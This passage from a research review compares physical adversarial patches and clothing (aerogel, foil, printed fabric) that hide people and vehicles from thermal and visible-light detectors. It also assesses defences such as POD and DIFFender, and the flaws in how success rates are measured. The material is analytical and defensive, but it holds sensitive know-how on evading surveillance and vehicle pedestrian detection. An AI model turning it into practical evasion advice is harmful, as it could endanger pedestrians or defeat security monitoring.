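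Suppose both detectors start at a score of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. One shape lowers the visible score to 0.1 and the thermal score to 0.7, which gives progress values of 2.0 and 0.5. Another lowers both scores to 0.45, which gives progress values of 1.125 each. The first shape has the higher total, but only the second hides the person from both detectors, because the first leaves the thermal score above the threshold.

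The software test used 120 image pairs in which the two YOLOv3 detectors originally recognised the person with high confidence. The program computed new patch shapes for each person, and the patches hid 73.33% of people from both detectors at once. The rate fell to 50.83% when the program instead maximised the sum of the progress values.

Using one shape against both detectors requires a compromise, because the best outline for one is unlikely to be the best for the other, and the material fixes both the colour and the thermal grey level. The journal version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), reports one such compromise. When the program also optimised the patches' position, the drop in thermal AP grew from 74.31% to 88.30%, while the drop in visible AP shrank from 99.19% to 94.31%. The share of people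 hidden from both detectors rose to 83.33%. How much effectiveness a shared shape loses overall is unknown without a comparison with shapes optimised for each detector alone on the same images.

Plain shapes did much worse. At the same size and position, a circle hid 15.00% of people from both detectors, while squares, rectangles and triangles hid at most 5.83%.

The team also filmed a person wearing the passive patches, using a threshold of 0.7.

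| Condition | ASR on film |
|---|---|
| Facing the cameras, 4 metres | 73.50% |
| Turned by 15° | 67.00% |
| Turned by 30° | 46.50% |
| 6 metres away | 71.00% |
| Sitting | 61.50% |
| Outdoors | 57.00% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that changes in conditions have little effect, but turning by 30° lowered the ASR by 27 percentage points. For the journal version, they optimised the shapes for several angles at once and report an average gain of 30%. They also report rates of 83.5% to 96.5% for a vehicle at distances of 1 to 5 metres. The vehicle may have been a scale model, because an ordinary camera 1 metre away could not fit a full-size car into the image.

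Colour is less restricted in Hu and Shi's printed poster. The print and cold patch share an outline, but the program can change the colours without changing the thermal pattern.

### Printed fabric and foil side by side

The aluminium-film clothing that Zhu and colleagues made in 2026 avoids both the dimming layer and the shared shape. It is divided into squares 2.5 centimetres wide, each made of one of two passive materials, printed fabric or aluminium film. The fabric can be printed in any colour but looks warm to a thermal camera, while the film looks cold but has a fixed metallic colour.

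The program therefore has to choose a material for each square and a colour for each printed square. At each step, it adjusts only the colours of a random 70% of the squares and only the materials of the rest. Without this random alternation, the attack success rate against the thermal YOLOv11 detector fell from 99.4% to 46.4% in software tests.

The team computed patterns for early-, middle- and late-fusion detectors from the same family, and for two separate YOLOv11 detectors. It then filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors, from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres, producing 5,220 image pairs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each detector at a threshold of 0.6.

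| Clothing or patch | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | Visible only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Unified aerogel patch | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Optimised clothing | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

Random film barely affected the fused detectors either, so the design matters for them too. The comparison with the aerogel patch is less informative because the volunteers held the patch in front of them while the cameras filmed from every side.

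In software tests, patterns computed for a single fused detector hid at most 1% of people from the YOLOv11 pair, but 49% to 92% from a pair of Deformable DETR detectors. Both pairs consist of separate detectors, so a lack of fusion cannot explain YOLOv11's resistance. A pattern optimised against all four systems at once worked much more widely, with an attack success rate of 76% to 99% against four other systems that the team had not used in the design.

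### Moving the thermal image

Fused detectors rely on a car being in nearly the same place in the visible and thermal images. CamoShift, from a September 2026 study, adds a camouflaged patch and uses software to break this match. The software erases the car from the thermal image, fills in the background and pastes the car back a short distance away. The same team, led by a different Zhu, also retested CDUPatch in software.

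The program limits the shift to 12, 24 or 48 pixels in each direction, depending on the car's size in the image. In the earlier example of a drone 100 metres away, 12 pixels would be about 1.6 metres on the ground.

Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector finds the car neither at its true position nor at the position of its shifted heat signature. A detector that follows the shifted signature has still found a car. On the DroneVehicle images, the attack success rate against YOLOv8 was 93.7% by the usual definition but 78.4% by the stricter one. Against the fused detector COMO, adding the shift to the camouflaged patch raised the stricter rate from 44.2% to 60.2%.

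The test was digital, and the study proposes no material that could produce the shift. The team compares the shift to the mismatch that occurs when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. That mismatch depends on the cameras and the motion, so the owner of a parked car could not create it with a patch. Foil over one end of a car might move the centre of its warm area, but the rest of the car would stay in place in the thermal image. The results therefore show a weakness in fused detectors, but not that passive camouflage can exploit it.

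### Does a second camera lower the success rate?

A second camera probably helps the detector a great deal against a pattern that works in only one band. The best evidence is the coating study, in which each layer alone had little effect on the fused detector. CamoShift's software tests also support this. Against COMO, what appears to be a visible-only patch had an ASR of 32.3%, which rose to 53.1% when the program added a matching thermal pattern. The size of the benefit is unknown because neither study tested the same single-band pattern against a single-camera version of the detector. The benefit would shrink at night, or if the detector relied too heavily on heat.

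Fusing visible and thermal images has not been shown to help detectors against a pattern designed for both bands. In the filmed clothing test, the fused detectors missed the wearer more often than the single-camera detectors did. However, they also missed more people in ordinary clothing, and they were different networks from YOLOv11, so the higher miss rates may come from the networks rather than from fusion.

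Keeping the detectors separate gives a clearer result, and the wearer then has to fool both in the same pair of images. On film, the visible YOLOv11 missed the wearer in 61.2% of images and the thermal one in 64.4%. So both missed the wearer in between 25.6% and 61.2% of the pairs, or about 39% if their misses were independent.

The second detector can't make such a system miss more people, although it can add false alarms. How much it helps depends on how often the two detectors fail together. A wearer who is far away or partly hidden may be hard to find in both images, which would push the share missed by both detectors towards its upper limit. In software tests, where the clothing fooled each detector almost every time, adding the second could hardly help.

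## Defences and how well they work

An operator with only a thermal camera can counter camouflage mainly by retraining the detector or by processing each image before detection. Researchers have tested both methods against thermal patterns since 2023. Reported reductions in attack success rate (ASR) range from less than 1 to 79 percentage points, partly because the tests used different patterns, detectors and settings.

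### Training on partly covered people

The first defence designed for thermal patches changes mainly the training images. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, call it patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD). A program pastes square patches onto the training images in random numbers, sizes, positions and angles. Some patches are black, some invert the grey levels beneath them, and some contain random noise. The detector learns to find people who are partly covered, and also to draw boxes around the patches as a second class of object. To give people priority, training minimises

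loss = 0.9 × L_person + 0.1 × L_patch

where the two terms measure classification errors for people and for patches. POD takes no longer than standard training because it needs no computed camouflage. A version trained on freshly computed patches took five times as long and worked about equally well.

The team trained YOLOv5 on 1,169 FLIR street images and tested it on 84 more, which show 154 people. The test patches included the blocks of HOTCOLD Block and a finely textured patch that no thermal material could reproduce, neither of which was used to train POD. A separate test used Wei and colleagues' single insulating patch on 97 images from CVC-14, another pedestrian collection. The table gives the average precision (AP) over five training runs.

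| Test | Standard training | POD |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR, no patch | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| FLIR, HOTCOLD Block | 36.2% | 76.4% |
| FLIR, finely textured patch | 20.7% | 79.0% |
| CVC-14, no patch | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| CVC-14, insulating patch | 50.1% | 91.3% |

POD recovered most of the lost AP in every test. With HOTCOLD Block, AP was only about 4 points lower than with a patch of random noise. Strack and colleagues therefore attribute most of the remaining errors to the blocks simply covering the body. They conclude that thermal patches are less effective than researchers had believed.

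They also report that POD improves detection when nobody wears a patch. The evidence for this is weak, since the gain was 1.6 points on 154 people in one collection and there was no gain in the other. The tests show no sign that POD makes detection worse in this case.

All of these tests were digital. Strack and colleagues argue that digital patches set an upper limit on how well physical ones can work, but UPPA's cooling patches later hid more people in filmed tests than in digital ones.

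### Nine defences against the aerogel coat

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* tested nine software defences against the optimised coat pattern, with much less encouraging results. The pattern had an ASR of 86.38% against an undefended YOLOv9.

| Defence | Method | Fall in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on images of computed coat patterns | 11.28 |
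| DIFFender | Finds and repaints patches | 10.27 |
| PAD | Finds and removes patches | 9.58 |
| Random patches | Trains on images with random black patches | 9.18 |
| SAC | Finds and removes patches | 8.67 |
| Pixel mask | Erases a random square of 20 × 20 pixels | 7.31 |
| Total variation minimisation | Smooths the image but keeps strong edges | 6.19 |
| Spatial smoothing | Replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | 4.52 |
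| Bit squeezing | Reduces 256 grey levels to 64 | 3.85 |

Even with the best defence, the coat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 75.10%. Both training methods used one patched image for every nine clean ones, because raising the patched share to two or three in ten cut average precision (AP) on clean images by more than 10%.

### Why the two papers disagree

Training on random black patches is similar to POD, but it lowered the coat's ASR by only 9 points, while POD raised AP against HOTCOLD Block by 40 points. One reason is probably that the coat study added patches to only 10% of its training images, whereas POD seems to apply them throughout the training set.

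A test in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, the paper on UPPA, supports this explanation. Retraining YOLOv3 on patched and clean images in a ratio of 5 to 1 reduced UPPA's ASR on the MFNet images from 86.21% to 28.16%.

The texture of the training patches matters less. When Strack and colleagues used only black patches, AP against HOTCOLD Block still reached 69.2%.

The coat's pattern is also harder to defend against. A detector that has learned to ignore one covered area can still use the rest of the body, but the coat's 36 squares surround the whole upper body. Neither team tested the other's detector, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from using YOLOv9 instead of YOLOv5.

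The use of different measures also exaggerates the disagreement. Suppose retraining raises a wearer's detection score from 0.2 to 0.6. The coat study used a confidence threshold of 0.7, so the wearer would still count as hidden. AP also counts lower-scoring boxes, so it could recover almost completely.

### Training on faint changes

Most adversarial training for detectors uses faint changes spread over the whole image instead of patches. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (KGAT) trains on changes of this kind, limited to 8 of 255 grey levels per pixel, and adds a rule based on heat. In most thermal images, some classes of object are reliably brighter than others. The program ranks the classes by average brightness, first using the true boxes and then using the detector's boxes, and calculates the correlation ρ between the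 two rankings. Each image then gets a training weight of

w = 1 − ln(1 + 0.5ρ)

The weight is 0.59 when the rankings match (ρ = 1) and 1.69 when they are reversed (ρ = −1), so an image with reversed rankings counts almost three times as much. A second weight is larger for images whose ranking is stable from scene to scene.

On FLIR images with faint changes, KGAT raised YOLOv8's AP from 7.9% to 52.9%. But the insulating patch still had an ASR of 65.63%, only 5.76 points lower than with the same training without the heat rule. Resistance to faint changes evidently carries over poorly to a large dark patch. The heat rule may also be less reliable against the patch, because enough insulation can make a person look darker than objects that are normally cooler.

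### Finding and repainting the patch

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes DIFFender, a defence that uses an image generator to find and remove patches. DIFFender adds noise to the camera image and has the generator estimate the clean image twice, once with a prompt tuned to find patches and once with an empty prompt. The two estimates differ most where there is a patch, so DIFFender averages three such comparisons, marks the areas with the largest differences, and has the generator repaint them.

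The generator was trained mainly on visible-light images, so the team adapted it with ten thermal images and tuned the prompts on eight attacked ones. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv3 missed in a software test on 128 night images from LLVIP.

| Defence | No patch | Insulating patch | Unified aerogel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| JPEG compression | 1.6% | 83.6% | 62.5% |
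| Spatial smoothing | 0.8% | 83.6% | 78.9% |
| Total variation minimisation | 10.2% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| DIFFender | 7.0% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

Smoothing and compression did little against the insulating patch, because they remove fine detail and thermal patterns have little of it. Reducing the number of grey levels doesn't help either, since a black patch stays black.

DIFFender is also the only one of these defences with results from filmed footage. It reduced the ASR of the unified patch from 76.6% to 19.5% when the wearer faced the camera. The reduction was smaller, from 53.9% to 28.9%, when the wearer was turned by up to 30°.

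These results are far better than the 10-point reduction in the coat study. The coat's designers ran DIFFender's published code, perhaps without the thermal adaptation, which may explain the difference. With the unadapted version in the LLVIP test, the insulating patch hid 47.7% of people, and the detector missed 42.2% of those without a patch. The coat may also make repainting harder because it leaves less of the body undisturbed to work from. The UPPA researchers tested another repainting method, which lowered the ASR only from 86.21% to 66.09%.

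### Comparing two cameras

DIFFender can process visible and thermal images, but only separately. None of these studies tested a system that raises an alarm when a visible-light detector finds a person but a thermal one does not. By day, such a system could probably expose the aerogel coat, which looks ordinary in visible light. It would be less useful at night, when the visible-light detector may find nobody, or against clothing designed to evade both detectors.

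### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and optimises the pattern again with it in place. Without this step, the test measures only how well an old pattern transfers to a changed detector. The coat pattern lost 28 points in software when the researchers moved it from YOLOv9 to YOLOv8, even though YOLOv8 had no defence. A defence can therefore look effective just because the pattern was made for a different detector.

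| Study | Did the researchers optimise the pattern again? |
|---|---|
| *Thermal Topology Collapse* | Yes, against adversarial training |
| *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* | Apparently |
| Strack and colleagues | Not stated |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | No |
| Wei and colleagues (DIFFender) | Only in visible light |

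The clearest adaptive test is on UPPA. Adversarial training cut the ASR to 28.16%, and a new pattern computed against the retrained detector raised it to 36.89%. These rates correspond to 29 and 38 people out of 103, so the rise could be due to chance. The defence kept most of its benefit in this test, but the search for a new pattern was short and had missed much better patterns in other tests, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

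POD's results are harder to interpret. Strack and colleagues mention 97 insulating shapes, one for each image, which suggests that they tested every detector on the same set. If so, part of POD's success may come from the shapes transferring poorly between detectors. The coat results, by contrast, are a problem for defenders, because the old pattern kept most of its effect even though nobody had adapted it to the defences.

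DIFFender is difficult to attack directly because some of its steps give no useful gradient. In visible light, Wei and colleagues replaced those steps with approximations and optimised patches against each defence. An image classifier protected by DIFFender still labelled 88.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0.4% for one protected by JPEG compression. This is encouraging, but the team did not repeat the test in infrared, where an attacker has different materials and a different target.

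### The cost on ordinary images

A defence runs on every image, including the great majority in which nobody wears camouflage. The KGAT experiments show how much adversarial training can reduce accuracy on such clean images. The table gives YOLOv8's AP on them, averaged over the object classes in each collection. SALC is an earlier form of adversarial training, to which KGAT adds the heat rule.

| Training | FLIR | M3FD | KAIST |
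|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.7% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| SALC | 59.2% | 71.2% | 62.0% |
| SALC with KGAT | 63.6% | 73.9% | 67.2% |

According to the KGAT paper's abstract, the method improves accuracy on clean images. For YOLOv8, this is true only in comparison with other adversarial training, since the standard detector was 5 to 8 points better. The exception is SSD, an older detector, which slightly outperformed its standard version on all three collections when it used KGAT and a redesigned network.

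The UPPA paper does not report AP on clean images after retraining. Its ASR counts only people whom the detector finds without a patch, and the published rates are consistent with 87 such people before retraining and 103 after. The retrained detector therefore seems to have found more people in clean images, although it may also have raised more false alarms. The original detector was trained only on FLIR images, so the gain may come from retraining on MFNet scenes. Familiarity with those scenes could then also explain part of the fall in ASR.

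Whether DIFFender reduces the total number of misses depends on how common patches are. Suppose 1,000 people in a crowd of 100,000 wear the insulating patch. At the rates in the LLVIP test, DIFFender would let YOLOv3 find about 700 more of the wearers but make it miss about 6,900 people without a patch. The total would fall only if more than about 9% of people wore one. Those extra misses might be acceptable to a guard looking for a single intruder, but not in a car that has to avoid every pedestrian.

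## How far the reported success rates can be compared

The filmed tests described so far used different detectors, confidence thresholds, distances and ways of counting. The table compares these choices for eight passive designs.

| Study | Detector | Threshold | Distance | Images | Filmed control pattern | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, aerogel clothing | YOLOv3 | 0.7 | 3, 5 and 7 m | 3,600 | Random, fully insulated | Mainly the fall in AP |
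| Wei and colleagues, insulating patch | YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 4 and 6 m | About 200 per condition | None | Misses among all frames |
| Zhu and colleagues, car stickers | Faster R-CNN | 0.6 | "Various" | 3,688 | Random | Misses among all cars |
| Long and colleagues, sun-heated boards | Not the one used in the design | 0.5 | 10–100 m | Not given | None clearly filmed | Detections lost, as a share of those without a board |
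| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, aerogel coat | YOLOv9 | 0.7 | 3, 5 and 7 m | 6,000 | Random | Misses among all people |
| *Thermal Topology Collapse*, cooling patches | YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 4.8–8.4 m | 232 | None | Misses among people found without the pattern |
| Chen and colleagues, foil patch | YOLOv5, apparently | 0.3 | 2–8 m | 2,400 | None | Not defined in the main text |
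| Zhu and colleagues, fabric and aluminium film | Five systems, including YOLOv11 | 0.6 | 2–15 m | 5,220 pairs | Random | Misses among all people, apparently |

All four studies with a clear filmed control come from the same Tsinghua group.

Even within one paper, falls in average precision (AP) can be measured from different baselines. In their software test of the aerogel clothing, Zhu and colleagues treated the detector's own output on unpatched images as the correct answer, so AP started at 100%. In their filmed test, they compared the detector's output with hand-drawn labels, and ordinary clothing already lowered AP by 4.0%.

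### One set of detections, several success rates

Suppose a team photographs ten people in the same positions with and without a pattern, and the detector gives them these confidence scores.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pattern | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| With pattern | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

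The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the threshold and on whether the team counts misses among all ten people or only among those the detector found without the pattern.

| Threshold | Found without pattern | Missed with pattern | ASR, all ten people | ASR, only those found without pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 60% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 80% | 71% |

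The same 20 scores give success rates from 11% to 80%, depending mostly on the threshold. Changing the denominator moves the rate by at most nine percentage points.

The choice of denominator usually makes little difference in the real studies too, because their detectors find most people who aren't wearing a pattern. If the detector misses a share m₀ of people in ordinary clothing and a share m₁ of people wearing the pattern, the pattern removes a share (m₁ − m₀)/(1 − m₀) of the detections. Using this share as the ASR lowers the result for the fabric and aluminium film clothing against the thermal YOLOv11 from 64.4% to about 60%.

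Software can test the same image with and without the pattern, so it is simple to count only people whom the detector finds without it. A camera cannot film the same moment with and without a garment, so a team has to decide which filmed images to count. *Thermal Topology Collapse* does not explain which images it counted. It lists 37 images at 7.2 metres, but its attack success rate of 96.55% matches 28 misses out of 29, so the researchers seem to have left out eight images. The rate among all 37 could be from 76% to 97%, depending on how many of those eight the detector missed.

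Long and colleagues subtract the number of objects detected with their patch from the number detected without it. If their count includes false detections, the difference would be only 15 for a pattern that hides 20 cars but creates five false detections.

The effect of the threshold varies greatly between patterns, so no single correction can convert a rate at one threshold into a rate at another. For the sun-heated boards, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 in software added about 12 points to the ASR. For the foil shape that Yong and colleagues filmed at 35 to 45 metres, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 added 82 points.

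A high threshold can also hide a real improvement. Chen and colleagues report that their urban pattern lowered the detector's score in a city scene from 0.42 to 0.13. This turns a detection into a miss at their threshold of 0.3, but at 0.5 or 0.7 the person would have counted as hidden even without the pattern.

The designers of the aerogel coat justify their threshold of 0.7 on the grounds that a lower one produces more false detections and that earlier studies used 0.6 or 0.7. They also tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in software, and the optimised layout beat the random one across that range. Still, an operator guarding a fence might choose a lower threshold than someone counting shoppers. Plotting the success rate for the filmed images against the threshold would let each of them find the rate that applies to their use.

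### When other teams re-run a pattern

Results differ most when one team tests another team's pattern. Chen and colleagues tested their own design and three earlier ones in software on YOLOv5, "under identical perturbation regions". The table compares the drops in AP they measured for the earlier designs with those the original designers measured in their own software tests.

| Pattern | Fall in AP, designers' test (points) | Fall in AP, re-run (points) | ASR, re-run |
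|---|---|---|---|
| Aerogel grid | 87.7 | 8.8 | 15.78% |
| Insulating patch | 88.0 | 8.9 | 23.66% |
| Unified aerogel patch | 74.3 | 8.2 | 21.32% |
| Random pattern | 57.9 | 7.4 | 5.43% |

In the re-run, none of the three designs lowered AP by even two points more than a random patch did. Chen and colleagues' foil pattern lowered it by about 60 points, so YOLOv5 was vulnerable to at least some patches.

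One likely reason for the drop is that the original tests of the insulating patch and the unified patch used a new shape for each image. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by running the official code for both before adapting them to cars. If Chen and colleagues used one shape for everyone, success rates would probably drop sharply, but they do not state in their main text whether they did.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* states that it adapted HOTCOLD Block, the design with warming and cooling pastes, to use one shared pattern for each image collection. The adapted version's ASR against YOLOv3 averaged about 45% over five collections, while the original study reported up to 89.9% with its larger blocks. Sharing a pattern probably caused much of that difference, although the images and block sizes also changed.

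This explanation does not apply to the aerogel grid, because Zhu and colleagues had already optimised it for all their training images together. The change of detector is a more plausible explanation. When they tested their YOLOv3 pattern on three other detectors in software, AP fell by between 13.7% and 32.7%, compared with 87.7% on YOLOv3. If Chen and colleagues used the published pattern instead of computing a new one for YOLOv5, poor transfer could account for most of the gap.

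The choice of YOLOv5 as the detector cannot by itself explain the insulating patch's result. In the defence study by Strack and colleagues, the patch roughly halved the AP of an ordinary YOLOv5, apparently with a separate shape for each image. This test used different images from the re-run, but it supports the view that fitting the shape to the image mattered more than changing the detector.

Limiting every pattern to the same small area probably put the aerogel grid at less of a disadvantage than it seems. Although the finished garment covers the wearer, the patches in the original software test were only 10% to 30% as tall as the person. Chen and colleagues varied the relative size of their own patch from 0.18 to 0.28, which may be a similar range.

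Random patterns, which were not fitted to any image or detector, lowered AP by 57.9 points in the clothing study but by only 7.4 in the re-run. Some difference between the tests must have made patches less effective in the re-run, such as the detector, the images, the patch area or the way the team drew random patterns. That difference would also have weakened the three optimised designs.

The rival designs may also have been tuned less carefully. By Chen and colleagues' figures, all three did worse than a plain black patch of the same size, even though they were optimised, so they were probably not used as their designers intended. Chen and colleagues report that their own pattern's ASR was "41% higher" than the black patch's. Their main result is 81.18%, so the black patch hid about 40% of people if they mean percentage points, or 58% if they mean a ratio.

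The car sticker study has a similar problem. Neither the insulating patch nor the unified patch was designed for this task, and Zhu and colleagues tested adapted versions of both on seven detectors. Random shapes beat the insulating patch on five of them and the unified patch on two. On YOLOv3, random shapes had an ASR of 50.00%, compared with 38.32% for the insulating patch and 39.82% for the unified patch.

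Researchers have little incentive to spend weeks improving the rival methods they test against their own. Even researchers acting in good faith may know their own settings well but run another team's code with its defaults. A low score they report for a rival method is therefore weaker evidence than a low score for their own.

Different teams also get different results when they re-run the same design. Long and colleagues measured an ASR of 33.7% to 46.9% for the unified patch on drone images of vehicles, at least 30 points above random patches. The gap was 16 points in the re-run by Chen and colleagues, and less than two points on Faster R-CNN in the car sticker study. A design's measured advantage over random patches therefore depends heavily on who adapts it and what they adapt it to.

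Some comparisons that look like new tests reuse published results. Wei and colleagues list an AP of 12.05% for their insulating patch, 12.30% for the aerogel grid and 35.88% for the light bulb pattern. The last two figures are exactly 100 minus the originally published falls in AP. Wei and colleagues also kept only test images in which the detector found the person with high confidence. The patch has a 0.25-point advantage over the grid, but the two were therefore probably tested on different images. The filmed comparison with the clothing also used data from the earlier paper rather than a new recording of the garment.

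The insulating and unified patches probably scored low when re-run mainly because they were no longer fitted to each image. For the grid, the change of detector seems a more likely cause. A test could separate the causes by starting from the original setup and changing one thing at a time: the detector, then the area, then the number of images that share a pattern. The insulating patch's original 93.60% is for patches fitted to individual images, and the 23.66% is for one rival's adaptation, so neither figure predicts how a single patch would perform on a person walking down a street.

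### From single frames to a walk past a camera

An ASR counts frames, but a person trying to avoid a camera needs the detector to miss them for a whole walk. If the detector misses the person in a share p of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance that it misses them in all of n frames is

P = pⁿ

If a detector has an 80% chance of missing the wearer in each frame, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For a 90% chance of going undetected in all ten frames, the wearer would need a miss rate of about 99% per frame.

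Real frames are not independent, which can raise the chance of avoiding detection in every frame. Suppose a pattern has an ASR of 99% on half of all walks and 61% on the other half, perhaps because the wearer faces the camera on some and turns sideways on others. The average is still 80%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now about 46%. If the pattern worked perfectly on 80% of walks and never on the rest, the chance would be 80%.

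The indoor test by Chen and colleagues shows how unevenly detections can be spread across videos. They recorded 24 videos of 100 frames each, and the detector found the wearer in about 133 of the 2,400 frames, giving an overall ASR of 94.45%. For the views from 45° to either side, the ASR was 91.6%. If the front and the two sides each had the same number of frames, the ASR from the front must have been about 100%, so nearly all the detections came from the side views. If detections had been independent from frame to frame and equally likely in every video, almost every video would have contained at least one.

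Given those averages, the wearer could have gone undetected throughout anywhere from eight to 21 of the 24 videos. This range cannot be narrowed from the published rates, but the researchers could find the exact number by counting the videos without a detection.

The result also depends on what the system does with each detection. If the ASR is 80% and frames are independent, then over ten frames a system that raises an alarm after one detection would miss the wearer 11% of the time, and one that waits for three detections would do so 68% of the time. A tracker, which links detections across frames, could also keep following someone through several missed frames once it has found them.

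A more useful test would measure how often the system raises no alarm when people walk past a camera with and without the pattern. It could also record the distance at which the detector first finds each person. For a detector on a car, that distance matters more than the share of frames missed.

### Detectors, replication and use outside research

The detectors in the table are old by 2026 standards. The newest, YOLOv9 and YOLOv11, date from 2024. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and YOLOv3 from 2018, yet the 2026 test of cooling patches used only YOLOv3 on its footage of people.

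Newer detectors are sometimes harder to fool, but not always. The foil pattern did far worse against YOLOv8 than against YOLOv5 in software tests, but the aerogel coat optimised against three detectors did almost as well against YOLOv11 as against the older YOLOv7 in filmed tests. A high success rate against YOLOv3 therefore gives little indication of how well a camouflage would work against a current detector.

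These studies used detectors that the researchers had trained or adapted themselves, mostly from public code and public images. Long and colleagues, for example, recorded with commercial DJI drones but ran their own detectors on the recordings. A commercial surveillance or driver-assistance system might use private training data, a different threshold, tracking or a second sensor. Some of these differences would make a pattern less effective, but a company could also save computing power by using an older or smaller network, which might be easier to fool. Only a test of the complete product would show the combined effect.

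The eight studies are also not fully independent. Four come from the Tsinghua group, and Jiahuan Long worked on both the sun-heated boards and the cooling patches. Researchers in the same group may share cameras, software and measurement methods, so agreement between their studies is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups.

The unified aerogel patch comes closest to having been replicated on film. Wei and colleagues reported an ASR of 73.50% from the front, and the DIFFender defence study, which has the same first author, later measured 76.6%. The Tsinghua group measured much lower rates, but its test included views from every side, so its results do not contradict the earlier ones. A fair replication would need a separate team to make the patch, film it from the original angles and use the original detector and threshold.

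The studies in the table describe experiments, and none reports the use of an optimised thermal pattern outside them. Ordinary thermal cloaks and camouflage nets are not evidence of such use, because they do not need a computed pattern. Field evidence would have to identify the computed layout and the detector, and show that plain material worked less well in similar conditions.
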